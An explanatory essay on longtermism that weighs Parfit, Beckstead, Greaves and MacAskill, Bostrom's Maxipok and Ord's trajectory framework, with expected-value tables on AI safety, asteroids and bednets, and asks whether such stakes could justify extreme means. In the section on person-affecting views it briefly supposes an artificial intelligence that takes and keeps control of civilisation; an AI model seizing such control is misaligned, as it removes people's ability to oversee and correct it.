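# Does the long-run path of civilisation outweigh any single outcome, and would that justify extreme means?

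## What does it mean to say the long-run path outweighs any single event?

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism roughly as the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority today. "Long-term" here means thousands or even millions of years, whereas planners of climate or poverty policy usually think in decades. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that what we do now matters mostly for its effects on the far future. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about both positions. Much of the dispute is about how large the effects of one event are compared with everything the remaining course of civilisation may contain, a comparison the British philosopher Derek Parfit stated briefly four decades ago.

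In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people then alive, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Everyone ranks these in the same order, but Parfit wanted to know which difference is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he believed the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater. He seems to have been right about most people's view. The Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, reports a later study that put a version of the question to people and found the pattern he had predicted.

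Counting deaths supports the popular view that killing the first 99% of people makes a greater difference than killing the last 1%. In a world of ten billion people, a war that kills 99% takes 9.9 billion lives, and killing the survivors adds a hundred million, about a hundredth as many. Parfit reached the opposite verdict because killing the survivors would also end civilisation's future. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If people do not destroy themselves, the history of civilisation so far may be only a tiny part of the whole, which Parfit likened to a fraction of a second in a day. (Five thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to 0.43 seconds.)

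He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who measure the value of an outcome by the sum of happiness in it, would point to all the happiness that extinction would prevent. Others see little value in the mere sum and care about what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called ideal goods: the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community. They would think extinction so bad because it would prevent the highest achievements in these areas, which would have come in later centuries.

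Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone works only if the surviving 1% recover. If they die out, the first war also destroys the future and is about as bad as the second. It therefore matters what "single outcome" means. If the survivors rebuild within a few thousand years, the war is a horror within a long history that continues much as it would have done. Saying that the path outweighs the war then means comparing ten billion deaths with a future that may hold thousands of times as many lives. Extinction is different because it leaves no later path to weigh against it. Considered only as the death of everyone alive, it is about 1% worse than the war with survivors. Nearly all the remaining difference is the loss of the future. Someone who objects that nothing could outweigh the end of humanity is probably already counting that loss.

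### Beckstead's thesis

The philosopher Nick Beckstead turned Parfit's thought into a general claim in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He argued that "from a global perspective, what matters most (in expectation)" is that people do what is best, again in expectation, for the general course their descendants will follow over the coming millions of years and more. He calls that course the world's development trajectory. One can picture it as a set of graphs over time, showing wealth, technology, happiness, and how well things are going overall. The argument depends on the last graph, which shows how good things are at each time and how long the line continues.

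The two qualifiers narrow the thesis. "From a global perspective" means that Beckstead is discussing priorities for the world as a whole. What is best for a particular person to do varies much more, and he says the claim is harder to justify there. "In expectation" means that he is ranking prospects in light of what people know, not actual results. The usual measure of a prospect is its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300. Its expected value is 0.01 × £300 = £3, although the ticket pays either £300 or nothing.

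Beckstead also considers only good and bad consequences, leaving aside whose responsibility the far future is, what sacrifices a generation owes, and how any of this weighs against justice or special obligations. He doesn't want everyone to think about the far future all the time. A financial trader may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every trade, and altruists may likewise do more good by following simple rules. He claims only that the thesis could well be true and deserves more credence than most thoughtful people give it.

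Ordinary acts can change civilisation's long-run path. Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The fairly short-run and fairly predictable benefits, which Beckstead calls proximate benefits, are mainly improvements to the child's life. But the parents also have more free time, the school spends less on special help, the child grows up to be a more productive worker, and each of these changes affects other people, who affect others in turn. If these ripple effects continue for long enough, they may far outweigh the proximate benefits. Someone who believes the far future is overwhelmingly important could therefore favour ordinary good works. Beckstead suspects that some have larger ripple effects than others, and that hospice care, for example, has smaller ones than improving people's computers. He also says that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions extend or how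 positive they are, so it remains open whether the best way to shape the future is to educate talented children or to track asteroids.

Most calculations in this literature concern preventing existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. His rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is that impartial altruists should maximise the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe. Beckstead doubts that this is the only goal worth pursuing, but he uses it to show how much is at stake.

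Beckstead thinks it would be overconfident to give civilisation less than a 1% chance of lasting a billion years. If it does last that long, he gives it at least a 1% chance of spreading among the stars and surviving for about 100 trillion years. Multiplying 0.01 × 0.01 × 100 trillion years gives 10 billion expected years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then add 10,000 expected years, or a hundred centuries. A triumph of ordinary benevolence that made the present century go twice as well would add one century's worth of value. If future centuries are on average as good as this one, the tiny cut in risk is therefore a hundred times better. Beckstead notes that this comparison ignores the triumph's ripple effects, which could be large. The 10 billion years also come entirely from a scenario to which he assigns one chance in 10,000.

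### A claim about value, a claim about options and a claim about duty

People who say the long run matters most may mean any of several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

People who say the long-run path outweighs any single event may mean only that most of the value lies ahead. If history goes on for another million years, most of what is good and bad in it has yet to happen, and no war or rescue amounts to more than a small part of the total. Someone can accept this without changing how they act. Most of the value in the universe might lie in distant galaxies, but that would give nobody on Earth a reason to do anything, because nobody here can affect it.

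A claim about our options depends on how much we can influence the future, as well as on how large the future is. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill call their claim axiological strong longtermism, axiology being the theory of what makes outcomes better or worse. It says roughly that the value of our most important options depends more on their far-future effects than on anything else. More exactly, it says that in the most important decisions today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins a surprisingly long time after the decision, say a hundred years. Greaves and MacAskill think our choices can do many times more good after the next hundred years than during them, but they don't think the nearer good is small.

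The claim is limited to the most important decisions, which narrows it a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill defend it for a society or a philanthropist with money to spend on any cause, and for a graduate choosing a career. They think it might also cover choices such as whether to have a child, but that this is far from obvious. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney say the standard arguments establish a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is plausible.

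The claim about duty, deontic strong longtermism, is that far-future effects are the most important determinant of what we ought to do in those same decisions. It does not follow from the claim about options, because many moral theories allow that an act with the best results can be optional or forbidden. Greaves and MacAskill recognise this and give a separate argument for the claim about duty, based on how high the stakes are. Beckstead does not try to get from the claim about options to the claim about duty. The worry about extreme means applies to the claim about duty. Someone who holds only that far-future effects make some options much better than others has not yet said that anyone may do anything to bring those options about.

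### How many lives, and compared with what?

The case for the claim about options starts with an estimate of how many people could live in the future. Greaves and MacAskill take six scenarios from Newberry, who estimated how long civilisation might last in each and how many lives it could support per century. "Digital life" means conscious beings that run on computers. Greaves and MacAskill include these beings in the count, assuming that their moral status would be at least comparable to ours.

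| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The top row is a conservative estimate. Ten billion lives a century for ten thousand centuries, or a million years, makes 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) future people.

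An expected-value argument uses the average of such numbers, weighted by their probabilities. Optimistic possibilities can raise this average far more than pessimistic ones lower it. Coming to believe there is a 50% chance of no future people at all only halves the expected number. But if the starting estimate is ten billion people per century for one million years, moving 1% of one's credence to a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises the expected number a hundredfold. The largest scenario to which one gives any credence therefore tends to determine the result. Even a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected number.

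Greaves and MacAskill believe that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. Because readers might distrust a conclusion that depends on unlikely scenarios about settling the galaxy, they also do the calculation with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the figure for a species that stays on Earth. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley also reach 10¹⁴, but from a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years with ten billion people in each century. The match offers only limited reassurance, because the first estimate assumes that humanity lasts a million years, while the second relies on a small chance that it lasts a thousand times longer. It does show that an estimate of 10¹⁴ doesn't depend on space settlement.

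For the near-term side of the comparison, Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets, which the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated to save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near term, though they admit that some more speculative project might beat it. The figure excludes any effects bednets have on the far future. They say that handing out bednets could also be the best way to make the far future go well, but they would find that coincidence suspicious.

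They then need to show that a condition they call the benefit ratio holds. The condition is that the greatest expected benefit one can bring to the far future, without doing net harm in the near future, is many times the greatest expected benefit one can bring to the near future. A little algebra connects this to the claim about options. Let N be the most near-future good that any option offers, and suppose that some option does no net near-term harm and brings k × N of far-future good, where k is large. The best option overall must then be worth at least k × N. Now take any option within 10% of the best. It is worth at least 0.9k × N, and at most N of this can come from the near future, so at least (0.9k − 1) × N comes from the far future. If k is 4,000, that minimum is almost 3,600 times the most near-future good that any option offers.

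This establishes the clause about much larger far-future benefits. To establish the other clause, that near-best overall means near-best for the far future, Greaves and MacAskill first exclude every option that does net expected harm in the near term. Without this restriction, some brutal option might do far more for the distant future than any harmless one, but so much harm now that it is not close to best overall. The best option overall would then fall well short of the best for the far future. They call the restriction innocuous, and it is for a donor choosing among charities, but it is less so for the question of extreme means because it removes the options that critics have in mind. If the future gain from a brutal act dwarfed its present harm, an unrestricted ranking by expected value would put that act at the top.

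### One case, worked through

The case in which Greaves and MacAskill get their largest numbers is spending to make advanced artificial intelligence safe. Expert judgment, they report, tends to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from that source at between 1% and 10%. They assume only 0.1% over the coming century. They further estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise occur. Multiplying 0.001 by 0.01 gives 0.00001, so the money lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake the sum runs:

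- 10¹⁴ lives × 1/100,000 = 10⁹ lives saved in expectation;
- $1 billion ÷ $100 = 10⁷ portions of $100;
- 10⁹ ÷ 10⁷ = 100 lives per $100;
- 100 ÷ 0.025 = 4,000 times the bednet figure.

Even if the billion dollars lowered the risk by only one in 400 million, it would do as much good as the same sum spent on bednets. The argument also applies to smaller donors if a gift's effect is roughly proportional to its size, as Greaves and MacAskill think it is. A smaller sum buys a smaller chance of averting disaster, but it also buys fewer bednets, so the ratio of their benefits stays about the same. A small donor's probability of making any difference is minute, though, and whether one should then follow expected value at all is a separate problem.

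Their other cases come out less comfortably, as their estimates of lives saved per $100 show.

| Spending | With 10²⁴ future lives | With 10¹⁸ | With 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Asteroid tracking, 1996–2012 | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
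| Bednets, near-future effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

With an expected 10¹⁸ future people or more, every option beats bednets. With 10¹⁴, pandemic preparedness falls a little short, and looking for the remaining large asteroids falls short by a factor of about 800. NASA's past asteroid survey comes out at twice the bednet figure, but that money has already been spent. Of the options still open, only AI safety beats bednets at 10¹⁴, and Greaves and MacAskill write that there is no hard quantitative evidence for it. Astronomers have catalogued the asteroids, whereas the figure of 1% of AI catastrophes averted is Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate.

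Estimates vary widely even for well-studied risks. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley also consider asteroids and assume 10¹⁴ future people. They rely on Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion deflection system would cut the risk of an extinction-level impact this century from one in a million to one in two million. That would save 50 million lives at $400 each, or 0.25 lives per $100, ten times as many as bednets. The table's figure for detecting the remaining asteroids is 0.00003, several thousand times lower, although the two estimates share two authors and the same assumed future. The projects differ somewhat, but most of the gap comes from the risk figures. For the table, Greaves and MacAskill start from a 1 in 150 million chance of a very large impact, suppose that such an impact has a 1% chance of ending humanity, and assume that preparation would remove 5% of that danger. Because the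 inputs can vary this much, the 4,000 to 1 ratio should be treated with caution.

Greaves and MacAskill give an example of inputs under which their own best case fails. They still assume 10¹⁴ future people, but set the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001% and suppose that $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk. Spending on AI safety then saves 0.001 lives per $100, far fewer than spending on bednets. They consider this combination of beliefs unreasonable but acknowledge that this is contentious, and they list the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points of their argument.

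### Which assumptions carry the result?

The argument depends most on the assumption that a benefit counts for the same whenever it comes. Economists often apply a positive rate of pure time preference, which shrinks the value of future welfare by a fixed percentage a year merely because it is later. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest rate would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, an endless stream of lives counts for about as much as its first hundred years would without any discount. In the worked case, with ten billion lives a century, the whole future shrinks from 10¹⁴ lives to about 10¹⁰, and the billion dollars for AI safety saves 0.01 lives per $100, which is fewer than bednets save.

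So the argument depends heavily on whether such discounting is defensible, and most moral philosophers think it is not. Beckstead repeats an example of Parfit's in which someone buries broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, either 10 or 110 years from now, and suffers the same injury. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the earlier injury is more than a hundred times worse, which is hard to believe. One good reason to prefer a pound today to a pound in ten years is that people expect to be richer later and will get less out of it, but as Greaves and colleagues point out, pain and joy do not come to matter less in that way. Economists are more evenly divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of specialists in which 38% agreed with a zero rate.

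A less familiar assumption is that the values of different periods of history can be added together. Beckstead calls his version Period Independence. It holds that, by and large, how much a period contributes to the value of the whole does not depend on what happens in other periods. To test it, he imagines leaders who decide, mostly for the sake of later generations, that an asteroid defence is well worth its cost. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by people from an unreachable region of space and time, and that a great many of these people once lived wonderful lives. If extra good lives matter less the more of them there have already been, the leaders should now care less about the asteroid. Beckstead finds that unreasonable, and most readers will probably see the appeal of his view. People who think steady improvement is better than steady decline with the same total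 value will still want to allow some dependence between periods. Beckstead replies that avoiding extinction would probably be good by their standard too, since the human condition seems likely to improve.

Together, Period Independence and impartiality about time imply that there is no ceiling on how good the future can be. Beckstead gave the derivation in *Nick Beckstead*, an online discussion of his dissertation. If a good century adds the same value whenever it occurs and whatever surrounds it, then adding more good centuries increases the total value without limit. A reader had pointed out that Period Independence alone permits a ceiling, because one could give less weight to lives the further they are from some chosen place and time. Beckstead agreed that he had also been relying on impartiality about time. Without a ceiling, anyone who ranks prospects by expected value alone must rank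 a tiny chance of a long enough future above any sure benefit, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

Greaves and MacAskill value future lives using total utilitarianism, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare in it, and they assume that future lives will on average be well worth living. They argue that their conclusion doesn't depend on total utilitarianism. Aversion to risk seems, if anything, to strengthen the conclusion, since the projects in question are forms of insurance against disaster, and giving priority to the worse off makes little difference. The conclusion also changes little on the moderate views Beckstead considers, on which creating a happy person is good, but less good than helping an existing person by the same amount. If new lives count for a tenth, the advantage in the worked case drops from 4,000 to about 400.

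A strict person-affecting view poses a more serious problem. It holds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. People whom extinction prevents from existing cannot be worse off, so the 10¹⁴ missing lives do not count. Greaves and MacAskill answer that one can also influence futures in which a vast population exists either way. They describe an artificial intelligence that takes and keeps control of civilisation, and an authoritarian ruler who uses such a system to make his ideology permanent. Lowering the chance of either makes later lives better without determining whether there will be any. The same answer works for pessimists who expect the future to be bad overall and would not regret losing it. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley add the example of climate change, which could leave later civilisation worse off indefinitely.

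The answer fails on some person-affecting theories, which hold that any two outcomes with different people in them are impossible to compare. Almost any policy with large effects changes who is born, and Greaves and MacAskill reject these theories as implausible for that reason. The answer does work on the more usual person-affecting views, but the asteroid and pandemic cases, which have the best evidence, then lend it much less support because they are about extinction. The remaining worked example is the AI case, whose numbers are based on judgment.

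## Is survival the outcome that matters most, or the path that follows it?

Asteroid defences and vaccine stockpiles make civilisation more likely to survive, but they do little to determine what it will be like. Someone who cares about the far future has reason to care about both survival and what follows it. These can conflict, because a measure that keeps humanity alive may also leave it worse governed for as long as it lasts. Bostrom's Maxipok rule gives priority to avoiding existential catastrophe. If the rule is right, almost any loss short of catastrophe is worth accepting for a little more safety, and extreme means become much easier to defend.

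### Why Bostrom put safety first

In 2003 Bostrom compared the expected loss from existential risk with the loss from settling space later. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today can speed up or delay space settlement by decades at most. If the future lasts a billion years and goes about equally well throughout, a 1% chance of losing it is as bad in expectation as a ten-million-year delay. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who add up welfare and follow expected value should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" (quoted in MacAskill and Assadi 2026, *Beyond Existential Risk*).

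Ten years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. Even on his most cautious estimate of the future population, 10¹⁶ lives without any settlement of space, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives. He meant the rule to help people decide where a limited supply of altruism would do most good, and did not claim that it always holds, since there are other moral ends.

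Maxipok requires more than survival, because Bostrom counts other outcomes besides extinction as existential catastrophes. Humanity might survive but never come close to the technology it could have reached. It might reach that technology but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", for instance if machines without consciousness replaced people and nobody remained to enjoy the wealth. Or it might start well and later ruin its prospects. MacAskill and Assadi add a permanent global totalitarian regime.

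So a bad enough path already counts as a catastrophe. The dispute concerns paths that are permanently worse, but not drastically worse. Nobody has fixed exactly where that line falls, and Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that writers use the term "existential catastrophe" in different ways. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, suggests that an existential catastrophe could leave at most about a tenth of the future's value. On that reading, a permanent loss of 5%, or even of half, doesn't qualify, and someone who follows Maxipok strictly would ignore it.

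In a 2013 reply to Beckstead, quoted by MacAskill and Assadi, Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if many about equally plausible futures range continuously from bad to good. He thought extinction fitted the two-way division well, and he mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best track over time. If there are only two kinds of future, we can improve our prospects only by making the good kind more likely, whereas in a continuous range people may do as much good by turning a mediocre future into a better one.

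### Splitting an act's value into two parts

MacAskill and Assadi separate these two ways of doing good with a short formula. Let P be the probability that civilisation avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. Write x for the act in question and b for a baseline in which the agent simply wastes the time or money. If a catastrophe is worth zero, the act has an expected value of Px × Kx and the baseline has an expected value of Pb × Kb. The gain from the act is therefore:

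Px Kx − Pb Kb = (Px − Pb) Kb + Px (Kx − Kb)

They call (Px − Pb) Kb the act's existential impact, the value it adds by making catastrophe less likely. They call Px (Kx − Kb) its trajectory impact, the value it adds by making the future better if no catastrophe happens. If we draw a rectangle whose width is the chance of survival and whose height is the value of surviving, existential impact makes it wider and trajectory impact makes it taller.

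Their main example, Strong World Government, is a case where the rectangle gets wider and shorter. Small terrorist groups have gained biological weapons that could kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments unite in a strong world government, the risk of extinction from such weapons this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government permanently reduces cultural and moral diversity and increases authoritarian control, which makes civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. Setting the value of the undamaged future at 1, the calculation runs:

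- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01;
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05;
- total: −0.04.

Without the world government, the expected value is 0.99. With it, humanity is certain to survive this threat, but the future is worth only 0.95. Someone who followed Maxipok would support the government anyway, because a 5% loss is not an existential catastrophe. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, describes this in its summary, *Against Maxipok*, as "saving the world in a way that makes it worse".

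The break-even point is a permanent loss of 1%. At that level, the future under the world government is worth 0.99, the same as a 99% chance of an undamaged future. More generally, the largest share of the future's value worth giving up for safety is (Px − Pb) ÷ Px, which equals the size of the risk when a measure removes that risk completely. If the terrorists posed a 10% risk, the world government would gain 0.10 from safety and lose 0.05 from the damage, a net gain of 0.05. The example therefore proves nothing about world government in general, only that the right choice depends on the size of the permanent loss, which Maxipok leaves out.

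The example also includes only one century of benefits but permanent damage. If the 1% terrorist threat recurred in each later century, the chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be 0.99⁶, or about 0.94. A permanent government that removed the danger throughout would then be slightly better, even with the 5% loss, if nearly all of the future's value lay beyond those six centuries. MacAskill and Assadi stipulate their figures to make a logical point, but a real proposal would need estimates of how long both the danger and the damage would last.

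The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Maxipok is false. Any heuristic will sometimes give the wrong answer, so he thinks the useful comparison is with other heuristics the same people might have followed. MacAskill and Assadi test a stricter claim: in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any act that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. "Near-best" might mean achieving 90% of the possible gain, and "close to near-best" 88%. Cotton-Barratt doubts that Bostrom would have accepted anything so strong. He has a point, and rival states could also agree more easily on a rule against ending the world than on whose values should last. But a government deciding whether to accept permanent authoritarian control can hardly rely on a rule that works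 most of the time, because it needs to know whether its own decision is an exception.

### Are there only two kinds of future?

Maxipok depends on a condition that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which concerns how much difference intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. Dichotomy is true if nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one where that difference is at or near zero and one where it is very high, and if nothing anyone does can move a future outside them. Trajectory impact will then always be small, as long as people can shift probability between the clusters and differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between them. The 5% loss under the world government could never happen, because a surviving civilisation would end up close to the best or close to worthless, whatever its constitution.

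One defence of Dichotomy is that a society that reaches some moral threshold would keep improving until it was nearly ideal. MacAskill and Assadi read Bostrom as suggesting that any civilisation good enough to achieve, say, 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%. Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the world. He might learn what is good and not care, or he might avoid hearing moral arguments that he suspected would change his mind. Even without a dictator, future people might never discover what is valuable, or earlier decisions might prevent them from acting on it.

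The convergence view also has an economic version. People's wish for personal comfort fades as they get richer, but their wish to do good may not, because there is always more good to do. If so, enormously rich descendants would spend nearly everything on doing good, even if they cared about it only slightly. But this argument shows only that resources would go to whatever desires never run out, and some of those are selfish, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. Moral desires can also be mistaken, and great wealth would make the mistakes larger without correcting them. MacAskill and Assadi, for example, imagine people building endless temples to their favoured god.

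A different defence is that value has a ceiling. On this view, more happiness always makes the world better, but by smaller and smaller amounts, so total value never passes some limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people, with little suffering and a thriving natural world. Hardly anyone would swap it for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If this utopia is close to the ceiling, many different futures may be nearly as good as possible, and survival is most of what matters.

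However, the ceiling would have to be at a convenient height, low enough for most surviving civilisations to come near it but high enough that the world is not near it already, since otherwise the future would have little to add. A ceiling also conflicts with Beckstead's Period Independence, because the good anyone could do today would depend on how many happy people had lived in ancient societies or on distant planets. And if the universe already contains a great deal of life, humanity can change the total only slightly. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so people who believed in a ceiling would often choose as if there were none.

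Suffering creates a more serious difficulty. There may be a limit to how good a future can be, but it is hard to believe there is a limit to how bad it can be, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. If badness has no limit, bad futures can fall anywhere from slightly to immensely terrible, with nothing to make them cluster. MacAskill and Assadi count roughly 10²² star systems that humanity could reach. If a utopia around one star is almost as good as a future can be, while a hell across all of them is 10²² times as bad, then even a one in 10²² chance of that hell makes the expected value of survival negative. On a theory meant to support putting survival first, promoting extinction might then be one of the best things to do. One may doubt that anybody would build such a hell, but it is difficult to be certain to one part in 10²².

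The last defence is that the best uses of resources are vastly better than nearly all the others. MacAskill and Assadi use the name "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If valorium is thousands of times better than what most civilisations would make, a civilisation that doesn't make it achieves almost nothing compared with the superb future of one that does. To support this defence, the best use must be compared with the uses that future people are likely to choose, not with every possible arrangement of matter. Most arrangements are worthless, but that doesn't show what people will choose, just as General Motors makes working cars even though most arrangements of matter are not working cars.

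The evidence on this is thin. In one survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That is some sign of extreme peaks, though far short of a factor of a thousand. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave in the same way. MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. They think most people's intuition is either to take the guarantee or to be unsure, which suggests that most people do not believe the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than the best moments of their lives. However, humans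 did not evolve to be happy, and other beings might have much higher peaks. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right given such weak evidence.

### Futures that are partly good

Even if valorium exists, a future might contain only some of it. Groups with different values might divide up space, and individuals might spend part of their wealth on good causes and the rest on themselves. If a third of all resources went to the best use and the rest to nearly worthless ones, the future would achieve about a third of its possible value. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that value could lie anywhere between almost nothing and the maximum, depending on the shares. People could also influence those shares. For example, raising the share of resources held by groups with better values from 30% to 31% would add about 1% of the maximum, even if the risk of catastrophe stayed the same.

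This seems to be their best argument, because it works even if many societies converge on good values or the best uses of resources are extraordinarily good. But it depends on there being fairly few groups. If thousands of independent groups divided up the universe, the good and bad ones would tend to average out. Most surviving futures would then have similar total value, nobody could change that total much, and avoiding extinction before the division would again matter most.

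MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is based on uncertainty. If someone thinks Dichotomy may be true but also takes seriously theories on which value varies smoothly, averaging the two views gives a spread that includes futures of middling value, so Dichotomy fails. They acknowledge that this does not always follow. The best futures might be so much better if Dichotomy is true that this possibility dominates the average, even if it is unlikely.

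They reply that such reasoning has no clear stopping point. Anyone who gives some credence to a theory on which the best use of resources is a thousand times better than ordinary uses should also give some to theories on which it is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. Unless credence falls as fast as the ratio rises, the most extravagant theories always dominate the expected value, which has no finite limit. A defender of Dichotomy might answer that Greaves and MacAskill's population estimates also depend heavily on the largest scenario to which anyone gives credence. But physics limits how many people the accessible universe can hold, while nothing obvious limits the ratios that a moral theory may imply. Still, anyone who accepts the large population figures needs to explain why unlikely but enormous possibilities should dominate estimates of population but not estimates of value.

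Cotton-Barratt prefers a weaker version of Dichotomy. He suspects that most potentially permanent arrangements that lead civilisation away from the best futures would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had, which would make them existential catastrophes. He accepts exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a good civilisation and a bad one, but thinks the weaker claim could still guide many decisions. He presents it as an intuition, and there is little evidence either way. If he is right, losses of only 5% are rare, but that hardly makes permanent authoritarian rule safer to try, because a government that locks in the wrong arrangement would probably lose more than nine-tenths of the value civilisation could have had.

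### What can change besides the length of the future?

Ord's framework describes the possible changes more precisely. Like Beckstead, he pictures humanity's trajectory as a graph of how good things are at each time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, which equals the curve's average height multiplied by its length. The method assumes that value can be assigned to particular times and added up. It therefore cannot represent a ceiling on the total value of all history, although it can represent diminishing returns to population within each period. It also measures only value, and Ord says it leaves out personal freedoms and unbreakable rules.

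He then asks what happens if people today move or stretch the curve slightly. In the table below, T is the length of the future in years, and v₀, vₑ and v̄ are the value per year now, at the end and on average. The symbols d and g stand for the size of the change, with g slightly above 1.

| Change | Added value if the end date stays fixed | Added value if the end comes sooner too |
|---|---|---|
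| Advancement: progress arrives d years earlier | (vₑ − v₀) × d | −v₀ × d |
| Speed-up: progress runs g times as fast | (vₑ − v̄) × (1 − 1/g) × T | −v̄ × (1 − 1/g) × T |
| Gain: every year is better by a fixed amount d | d × T | – |
| Enhancement: every year is g times as good | (g − 1) × v̄ × T | – |
| Lower near-term risk: survival is g times as likely | (g − 1) × v̄ × T | – |

An advancement is worth surprisingly little, because its value does not grow with the length of the future. If the sun's death or an asteroid determines when humanity ends, reaching every stage a year earlier adds a year at the final level and removes one at the present level. If humanity's own technology determines the end, faster progress also brings the end forward, so the only effect is to lose a year at the present level. Ord calculates that if humanity lasts a million years, advancing all progress by a year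 would be worth roughly as much as raising the chance of near-term survival by one part in a million. He thinks reducing the risk by that much is much easier. This supports Bostrom's 2003 comparison between risk and delay, at least if humanity spends most of its time at a high plateau.

An enhancement improves every future year by the same proportion, and its value follows the same formula as reducing risk. Suppose someone reduces the risk to humanity's survival from 20% to 19%. The chance of survival rises from 80% to 81%, which multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. Making every future year 1.25% better would do as much good. Better moral values could be an enhancement if they lasted. A gain is a fixed improvement, such as saving a species or a work of art whose value does not grow with civilisation.

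In Ord's terms, Strong World Government combines a risk reduction with a diminution, the opposite of an enhancement. It multiplies the chance of survival by 1/0.99 and the value of every later year by 0.95, so the expected value of the future falls by about 4%. This percentage doesn't depend on the length of the future or its average value, because both scale the benefit and the damage in the same proportion.

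### Would the changes last?

That cancellation requires permanent damage, and many people doubt that anything except extinction has permanent effects. Later generations can repair bad laws and abandon cruel customs, but extinction leaves no one to undo it. The dynastic struggles of ancient Egypt presumably felt momentous at the time, but it is hard to find any trace of them in modern politics. If the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, then survival is the only lasting thing we can influence.

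A related problem, which Ord raises, is that many improvements would have happened anyway. Somebody else would have made most scientific discoveries a little later, and farming began independently in at least five parts of the world. Changes like these only bring benefits forward. Existential catastrophes avoid this problem because they are irreversible by definition, which Ord sees as part of the reason to prioritise them. The essay *past and future trajectory changes* turns these worries into tests: a real trajectory change must last an extremely long time, must not have been inevitable, and must matter morally.

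The essay's most striking historical example is the Indian caste system. Genetic evidence shows that some groups living side by side have hardly intermarried for thousands of years, and texts from the second millennium BC already describe a hierarchy of castes. Persia, Greece and Rome had weaker class systems, which suggests that India's was not simply the inevitable result of conquest. The essay acknowledges that this is the hardest part to prove. The example is also subject to selection bias, because anyone searching for long-lasting customs will pass over the many that disappeared. And three thousand years is only 0.3% of a million, so the case shows that a harmful institution can survive for millennia, but not that its effects can last for most of humanity's future.

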